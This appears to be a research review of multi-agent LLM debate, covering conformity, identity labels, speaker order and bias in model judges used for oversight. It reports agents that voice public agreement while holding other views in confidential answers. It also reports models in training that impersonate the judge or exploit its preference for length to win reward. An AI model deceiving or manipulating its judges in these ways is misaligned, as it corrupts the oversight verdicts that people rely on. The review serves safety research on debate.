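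The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On GPQA science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when the prompt asked it to "reconsider" and 8.8% when asked to answer again. These rates are lower partly because they include questions on which the agents had all agreed.

Self-reflection also improved the group's accuracy as much as debate did. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at the start and 77.35% after either self-reflection or full-reasoning debate, although the debate used 57% more tokens.

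None of these conditions isolates the effect of identity. Every prompt with peers marks the agent's own answer as its own and numbers the peers, so these labels could cause some of the peer influence.

### What carries a peer's influence

Batra and colleagues also compared debate with a condition in which agents reconsider alone, then measured the effects of the answers and the reasoning in peers' messages separately. On Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answers moved an agent towards a disagreeing peer's choice by 0.59 logits, while the reasoning without its final-answer line moved it by 1.31. Reasoning usually reveals its conclusion even without that line, so the second figure probably includes some of the effect of the answer.

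Hao and colleagues kept a peer's wrong answer fixed and varied the text that came with it. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases with no explanation, 78.2% with generic praise that never addressed the question, and 87.0% with a plausible but wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. The wrong argument raised the adoption rate for both models, but generic praise raised it only for GPT-4o.

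GPT-4o's rates are inflated because the researchers chose questions on which it had been easy to mislead, and because the prompt always presented the correct answer as its earlier answer. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had actually given the wrong answer that the peer now proposed.

Many changes take place before an agent has reasoned. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the answers that changed in debate, this early answer matched the eventual one 65.4% of the time on Qwen, 52.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% on Gemma-4-E4B. Among answers that changed without peers, the rates were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. In a debate transcript, an agent may therefore sometimes be justifying a change it had already made when it read its peers' messages. This makes the team's tests of source labels more relevant to real debates, because those tests also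 recorded a preference before any reasoning. But about a third to a half of the changes did not yet show in the early answer.

To trace a change to its source, *Who Convinced Whom?* blocked the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text, from reaching the messages of disagreeing peers. This removed 132% of the messages' effect on Llama, 117% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen. A figure above 100% means that the agent favoured its own answer more than it did when neutral filler replaced the messages. Qwen's figure is lower because 24 of its 32 layers pass information forward by another route, which the researchers could not block. The method shows that the peers' messages caused the shift. It can't show which peer was persuasive when two gave the same answer, because the researchers blocked both.

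Peer influence also leads agents to make the same mistakes. Groups of three were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone. Batra and colleagues convert this dependence into an equivalent number of independent voters:

- effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation)

The correlation measures how much the agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. Three agents count as three voters when the correlation is zero and as a single voter when it is one. After twelve rounds on questions they initially disagreed on, debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone.

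### Who speaks first

In many of the debates described so far, all the agents reply at the same time. When they take turns instead, the first speaker has a large advantage. *When Order Matters* reports four-round debates between one stronger agent and two copies of a weaker model, using ten pairs of models and four sets of questions. Each side's starting position is the answer it gave alone. Among disagreements that ended with either side's answer, the stronger agent's influence is the share that ended with its own.

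| Strong agent's place and personalities | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First, no personalities | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Last, no personalities | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Last, strong agent disagreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Last, strong agent disagreeable and weak agents agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Last, strong agent agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

Moving the strong agent from first to last reduced its influence by 21 points and the group's accuracy by 2.3 points. Making it disagreeable restored a little under half of the lost influence and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weak agents agreeable as well increased its influence further but lowered accuracy, probably because the weak agents sometimes had useful things to add. The group without personalities was more accurate than the strong agent alone (62.3%), even when the strong agent spoke last.

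By contrast, the side that received an extraversion prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence whether the prompt asked for high or low extraversion. The added prompt may have mattered more than the trait. A prompt with every trait set to neutral would have tested this, but the comparison condition had no personality prompt.

The order effect may not come entirely from speaking early. A strong agent that speaks last reads answers from two agents running the same weaker model before giving its own, so it faces a majority as well as a delay. Placing the strong agent between the two weak ones would help separate these causes.

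Speaking first also differs from appearing first in a prompt. *When Order Matters* cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which viewpoints placed later in the prompt had more influence. In other experiments, placement had almost no effect. Shuffling the peers' answers changed strict conformity by less than two points in tests by Hao and colleagues. Batra and colleagues put the text labelled as the agent's own either before or after the peers' messages, and its position shifted preferences by at most 0.03 logits, about a fortieth of the label's effect. At least on Llama-3.1-8B, this makes order a less likely reason for the lean towards peers that Choi and colleagues found, and the wording of their instruction a more likely one.

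### Agreeing in public

An agent can also express agreement in public that it drops when told its answer is confidential. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, two agents discuss a promotion, a political bill or the submission of a manuscript. Each agent gives public answers, which enter the conversation, and off-the-record answers, which the prompt describes as confidential and which stay out of it.

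Without added background, the junior or more dependent agent's two answers took different sides 2.8% of the time. The rate rose to 39.9% when the background gave the agent something to lose by disagreeing openly, such as a position it owed to a sponsor. It was 0.5% when the background instead strengthened the agent's own role, so added detail alone does not explain the rise. Rates across the ten models ranged from 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

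The confidential answers may not be what the models believe. The prompts set up a workplace scenario in which a character has a reason to hide its opinion, and a model may just be playing that character. But the result still complicates any test of status labels, because an agent that yields to a superior may be persuaded or may only be avoiding open disagreement. Asking for a confidential answer as well could help distinguish the two.

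Tone can produce a similar gap between what agents say and what they choose. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. Agents reported strong agreement with their peers in 71% to 96% of replies when the prompt asked for a friendly tone, but in only 10% to 19% when it asked for a hostile one. Yet their final choice matched their initial one in 92% to 97% of comparisons. In debates like these, few answers change, so few changes could be due to a label. A study that measured influence by how agreeable the replies sound could still report a large effect.

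### Biased agreement without labels

A group can settle on a skewed answer even when nobody knows who said what. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, and the group's average choice runs from −1 (all choose one option) to +1 (all choose the other). When neither option is correct, the average in the next round is roughly:

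- next average = tanh[(conformity × number of peers seen × current average + bias) ÷ noise]

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1, and the noise corresponds to the sampling temperature. The group amplifies small leanings once conformity times the number of peers, divided by noise, exceeds about 1.

Suppose the bias divided by the noise is 0.05, so that 52.5% of agents initially choose the favoured option. If conformity times the number of peers, divided by the noise, is 0.5, that share settles at about 55%. If it is 1.5, the share eventually reaches about 94% with the same bias. With only a few agents, the change between these outcomes is gradual rather than sudden.

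Okawa tested this with agents that saw only a list headed "Others' answers". The agents chose between two neutral symbols, or assigned tasks to either a woman's name or a man's name. At low temperatures, small biases grew until nearly all the agents agreed. The same happened in a more realistic task, where agents choosing investments at a temperature of 0.1 converged on American stocks within a round or two.

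Low temperature can produce agreement without conformity. When the noise is small relative to a bias, every agent picks the favoured option, with or without peers. Okawa estimated negative conformity for the GPT models on the task with names. Under the formula, such models could never cross the threshold, so their agreement at low temperatures probably comes more from each agent's own bias. The growth over successive rounds in the investment task is better evidence of interaction.

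Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek weakened the consensus among Okawa's agents, even though they saw no model names. Final averages ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Del Giudice and colleagues found that visible model names divide mixed groups into factions. But if a mixed group fails to agree, an experimenter can't attribute the disagreement to the names without also running the group with the names hidden.

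### Controls for an identity experiment

The label-swap design, which fixes the opening answers and puts each label on each answer equally often, already deals with several of these causes.

| Other cause | Control | Does a label swap provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The strength, length or style of an argument | Use identical texts under every label | Yes, for the first reply |
| A bias towards one answer | Put each label on each answer | Yes |
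| The order of answers or speakers | Put each label in each position | Only if the experimenter balances positions too |
| Reconsidering without peers | Add a condition with no peers | It cancels the effect but does not measure it |
| Chance variation between calls | Repeat identical prompts | No |
| Pressure to agree in public | Ask for a confidential answer as well | No |
| Amplification within a group | Run the same group without labels | No |

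Ko and colleagues found that the length and rhetorical style of arguments can by themselves change an agent's decision, so it is important to keep the text the same.

Spontaneous revision should be equally common under both arrangements of the labels, so it should not affect the difference between them. An experimenter still needs the condition without peers to measure what share of the changes is due to a label. Instability also makes small effects harder to detect. If about half of all answers change, an experimenter needs roughly 2,200 independent replies under each arrangement for a label effect of three percentage points to be two standard errors above zero. Comparing the same question under both arrangements can reduce that number.

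For debates longer than one reply, the experimenter could start three versions from the same saved answers: one with the labels assigned one way, one with them swapped and one with them hidden. Each version would be repeated several times. The first replies would show how strongly the labels affect individual agents, and the final votes would show whether the group amplified that effect. The version with hidden labels would show how much the group's answers change without them.

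## What identity cues mean for debate judged by an overseer

Judged debate rests on the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws. An identity cue threatens this if it changes the verdict while the arguments stay the same. Debaters would then benefit from seeming trustworthy as well as from being right, and training models on the verdicts would reward both.

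Few experiments have given a debater a name or credential and observed how the judge responds, so most of what follows comes from related work on when debate helps a judge, on decision-makers with personas, and on models that grade labelled texts.

### When debate helps a weaker judge

Debate's early successes came when the judge lacked information the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and on those tasks debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

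Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates debate's successes from its failures. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic. They score judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, first in consultancy and then in debate.

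| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt, but remained significant. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether the critic's greater accuracy or the judge's checking matters more.

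The gpt-oss judge checked far less often in debate, yet its score barely changed, possibly because it partly relied on a critic about as accurate as itself. If so, the stable score would hide a real change, because a judge that has stopped checking depends on whom it believes. Elasky and colleagues did not vary the critic's label, so they can't show that labels sway such judges more easily. But Soffer and colleagues found that group labels had much less influence when models reasoned before answering, which is consistent with that possibility.

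Human judges may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about technology. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while other participants, who were assigned to consultancy, ended at about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of only 92 people, and the difference between the two groups' final accuracies could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better supported. Among model judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

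### A chair with a persona

A persona given to the decider can skew a verdict even when it appears on neither side of the debate. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents, in which the chair hears the others and then rules alone. The department discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once, replayed them word for word in every run, and changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy.

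Each case ran three times with each kind of chair. The last column shows how often all three runs would agree if the chair drew every ruling at random from its overall mix of rulings.

| Chair | Rules to operate now | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

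The autocratic and avoidant chairs were much more consistent than the chair without a persona, but mostly because they gave nearly every patient the same ruling. A chair that chose to operate in 93% of runs regardless of the case would give the same ruling in all three runs about 81% of the time. Agreement exceeded chance by 25 points for the chair without a persona, but by only about 4 points for each of the other two. An overseer who ran a judge several times and treated agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the two most biased chairs the most.

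"Biased" here means shifted relative to the chair without a persona, since the cases have no agreed right answer. The shift was mainly in timing. The avoidant chair usually ordered more tests first but still intended surgery in 88% of its rulings, while the other chairs intended it in all of theirs.

One case shows how a fixed policy can hide uncertainty. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs, while the autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, surgeons performed that operation first, but the man's walking continued to worsen, and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

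Some of these effects come from following instructions, because the prompt told the autocratic chair to rule quickly and the avoidant one to seek more evidence and prefer not to operate. Bai, Zhang and Wang therefore wrote a second version that described only personality traits, without mentioning treatment or tests. The autocratic chair then operated in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant one in 15%, preserving 57% and 76% of the original effects, respectively. This is better evidence that personality alone can shift a decision, although the deputy also read a description of the chair and may have contributed.

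### Judges with assigned beliefs

Personas have also improved a judge's accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge debates over whether claims about the disease were true. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the same claims using personas copied from the participants, including their age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

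| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| Human participants | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Telling the debaters about the judge's persona made a difference of only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The persona itself added at least 7.5 points, and the reason is unclear.

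Imitating the participants probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's higher accuracy with personas. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. Given how accurate GPT-4o and the participants were, they would have agreed about 58% and 61% of the time, respectively, if their errors were independent. Agreement beyond that level fell from about 10 points to 5 when GPT-4o took on the participants' personas. The longer prompt might have made the model weigh the evidence more carefully, or corrected a lean towards answering "true" or "false". An experimenter could test whether imitation matters by shuffling the personas so that each was paired with a different participant. If accuracy stayed at 77%, matching the judge to a person would not be the cause.

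Carro and colleagues gave their model judges stronger beliefs and got a much worse result. Each judge's prompt assigned it a true or false general belief about a technology, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had or had never existed. The judge then read a debate about a related detail. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one. Its average accuracy hardly changed, going from 52.3% to 50.8%, but the gap between judges with true and false beliefs widened.

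Other models reacted differently. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt instructed judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it for good reasons, so the scores may partly reflect which instruction each model prioritized.

The two studies probably differ because their assigned beliefs settle the answer to different degrees. Among the human participants whose views Rahman and colleagues copied, mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate before the debates, at 64.2% and 62.0%, so general attitudes to COVID-19 evidently left most of the specific claims open. A judge that believes supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is much less likely to accept a true statement about their history. A designer who wants varied judges could therefore first test each persona without a debate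 and reject any whose beliefs largely settle the question.

### Labels on the texts a judge compares

*Debate-to-Detect* (2025) comes close to directly testing how labels affect judged debate. Its models debate whether a news item is fake. One experiment varied the speaking order and the names of the two sides on 200 items and measured how much the judge's scores changed. But a side's name identifies the position it defends, not the debater, so even a large effect would not show that a debater's identity matters.

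The closest evidence on identity comes from judges that compare two finished texts. Marioriyad and colleagues found that these judges consistently favored texts attributed to experts, followed by humans, language models, and unknown authors. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two responses changed how often GPT-4o chose a given response by 18 points. Swapping "human" and "LLM" on creative writing changed it by 16 points for GPT-4o and 25 for Claude 3 Haiku. Neither model mentioned the label when explaining its choice, so an overseer who checked only the judge's written reasons would have missed the effect.

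Labels seem to matter less when the judge rates one text at a time. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a narrative statement to a person or a language model changed agreement by less than 1% in the highlighted comparisons. A slight preference can change the verdict in a forced choice between two similar texts but barely change a rating. Judged debate usually ends in a choice, so the larger effects seen in forced choices are probably the better guide.

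Other tests suggest the problem is widespread. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve biases, including responses to authority, gender and race, and found that most judges were susceptible to many of the twelve. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), the verdicts of simulated jurors with different profiles were driven partly by ideology or by affinity with the defendant. This resembles the favouritism between agents that share a persona, although the jurors heard from a defendant rather than two opposing debaters.

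A proper test would be fairly easy to run, because an experimenter could swap a credential between the debaters in existing transcripts. The debaters' arguments would stay fixed, whereas peers in a multi-round discussion could change theirs in response to the swap.

### Judges that favour their own work

Some judges also favour text that they wrote or identify as their own. This bias is hard to measure from raw scores, because a model that writes good answers should rate them highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent reference judgments of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates the bias statistically and finds a positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some older Claude models, and a negative one in Llama 3 8B.

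*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores, but some models' sets also scored well with other judges. After the researchers adjusted for the sets' quality and the judges' strictness, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between sets, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

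Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", regardless of who had made it. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. With research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

Individual judges could still be biased even though self-preference averaged near zero without labels. When Chae and colleagues included all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the rating, which is about as large as the label effect or larger. Naming models can also either increase or reduce self-preference. *UDA* (2025) cites earlier work by Koo and colleagues in which real names reduced it in larger models but increased it in smaller ones.

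Self-preference may matter less in judged debate than in ordinary grading. Researchers often use two copies of the same model as debaters, as Carro and colleagues did, so a preference for that model would help both sides equally. Self-preference could still skew the result when the debaters are different models and one is from the judge's family. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), judges kept their initial stance whichever models were debating. That shows little sign of favouritism, but judges that rarely change their stance leave little room for it to appear, and they also gain little from the debate.

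### How much a label costs

Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time when neither debater has a label. The odds of a correct verdict are 3 to 1, which is 1.1 in log-odds. Now give one debater a label that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of that debater winning. This is about the strength of the "expert" label in the GPT-4o comparison, where an 18-point swing between two evenly matched responses corresponds to 0.36. The judge's accuracy is then:

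- accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L), where L is 1.1 plus 0.4 if the label is on the correct side, or 1.1 minus 0.4 if it is on the wrong side

| Who has the label | Log-odds of a correct verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 1.1 | 75% |
| Always the correct side | 1.5 | 82% |
| Always the wrong side | 0.7 | 67% |
| Either side at random | 1.5 or 0.7 | 74% |

When the label is assigned at random, it helps the correct side in half the debates and the wrong side in the other half. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so accuracy falls by less than one point. When the label is always on the wrong side, accuracy falls by about eight points, eleven times as much, even though the judge is no more biased.

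The damage is also greatest on hard questions, where an overseer most needs help. Suppose the 75% is an average over easy questions, which the judge gets right 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 55% of the time. With the label always on the wrong side, accuracy falls to 93% on the easy questions and 45% on the hard ones. The judge would pick the wrong side more often than not on any question it gets right less than 60% of the time unaided.

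### Debaters that choose their presentation

Experimenters usually assign labels at random, but a debater trying to win would choose one that helps it. If both debaters claimed the same credential, the effects might cancel, but an honest debater may decline to claim a credential it doesn't have. The label would then appear more often on the side arguing for the wrong answer, which would move accuracy from the last row of the table towards the row above it.

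A small average bias across judges can also hide large biases in individual judges. If half of all judges favour a label by 0.4 and the other half penalise it by the same amount, the average bias is zero, but a debater that can predict its judge's bias can use the label only when it helps. The gender labels that Marioriyad and colleagues tested had effects in both directions, so their small average effect is a poor guide to what a debater could gain by choosing when to use them.

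Training could teach debaters to exploit such opportunities without anyone intending it. The label in the example raises a debater's chance of winning from 75% to 82% when the debater defends the truth and from 25% to 33% when the debater defends a falsehood. Because the reward goes up in both cases, training would encourage debaters to present themselves this way as well as to defend the truth.

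In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in mathematics. They trained a model to convince a weaker judge that its solutions were correct, either alone or against a critic. The model trained alone learned to add commentary that posed as the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such commentary. Hiding the labels in the judge's prompt would not have removed this cue, because the model was in effect writing its own identity labels.

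Adding a critic can protect a judge from some kinds of misleading presentation. When the model trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge rewarded it more. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer, and the impersonation did not develop in the main experiment. For comparison, a model trained with an answer key peaked at 77.3%.

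The protection depended on the rules, however. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long responses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think trained debaters will exploit the judge by default unless the designer restricts them. They also tried prompting the critic either to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way with both prompts. Telling debaters not to use their identity to sway the judge might fail in the same way if using it still won debates.

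Changes in presentation can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that such changes shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points on average. They selected the debates because the same changes had already swayed an AI judge.

### What carries over from peer debate

Of the identity cues, credentials are probably the most likely to affect a judge the same way they affect a peer. They changed verdicts when models compared finished texts, and they swayed peers in the experiments on track records and safety audits. But a debater's credential may not be evidence for the judge, even if the same credential would be good evidence coming from a peer.

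When a reliable peer chooses an answer, that choice is a reason to believe it. But if a coin toss assigns the answer to an expert debater, the expert will argue for it whether or not it is true, so the judge should not change its confidence until it has read the argument. The debater's record of quoting accurately would still matter, because it helps the judge decide whether to believe individual claims. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the critic decides for itself whether to agree with the solution, so its past reliability is evidence for its verdict.

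The effects of gender and race labels carry over less clearly to a judge. Race labels, for example, swayed GPT-4o when it was being persuaded, but barely affected it when it judged two texts. If that is because a judge sees both labels together, the bias could reappear in consultancy, where the judge hears from only one advocate.

The preference for one's own group is less certain to carry over to judged debate, because it requires the judge to have a group, and an ordinary judge's prompt need not assign one. A prompt that describes the judge as a safety-audited system, or gives it a political persona, could do so. The experiments with simulated jurors make this plausible, but they don't show how strong the effect would be with an opponent present.

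Several other findings depend on features that a standard judged debate lacks. The judge has no earlier answer in the transcript for a prompt to mark as "yours", unless the designer asks for a verdict before the debate and shows it again afterwards. Each side has only one debater, so there is no majority to follow. A debater with an assigned side cannot give in, so a persona that makes an agent yield cannot change the outcome that way, although it can still weaken the agent's arguments. Because the judge gives only one verdict, a small bias cannot grow over later rounds.

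Anonymization is also simpler, because the judge can follow the exchange using neutral names, such as A and B, assigned at random. These names don't hide writing style, however.

A jury changes this, because judges who deliberate are debating as peers. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, give separate verdicts and then discuss them. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the jury had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

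In seven-judge panels of the same model, minority judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6% of the time). In panels that mixed models and demographic personas, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8% versus 11.1%). Since the mixed panels changed both the models and the personas, it is unclear which change helped.

Judges can avoid this pressure by voting without discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The same method did not significantly improve the accuracy of model juries. Even when they vote separately, copies of one model may share a bias towards the same label, which voting cannot cancel.
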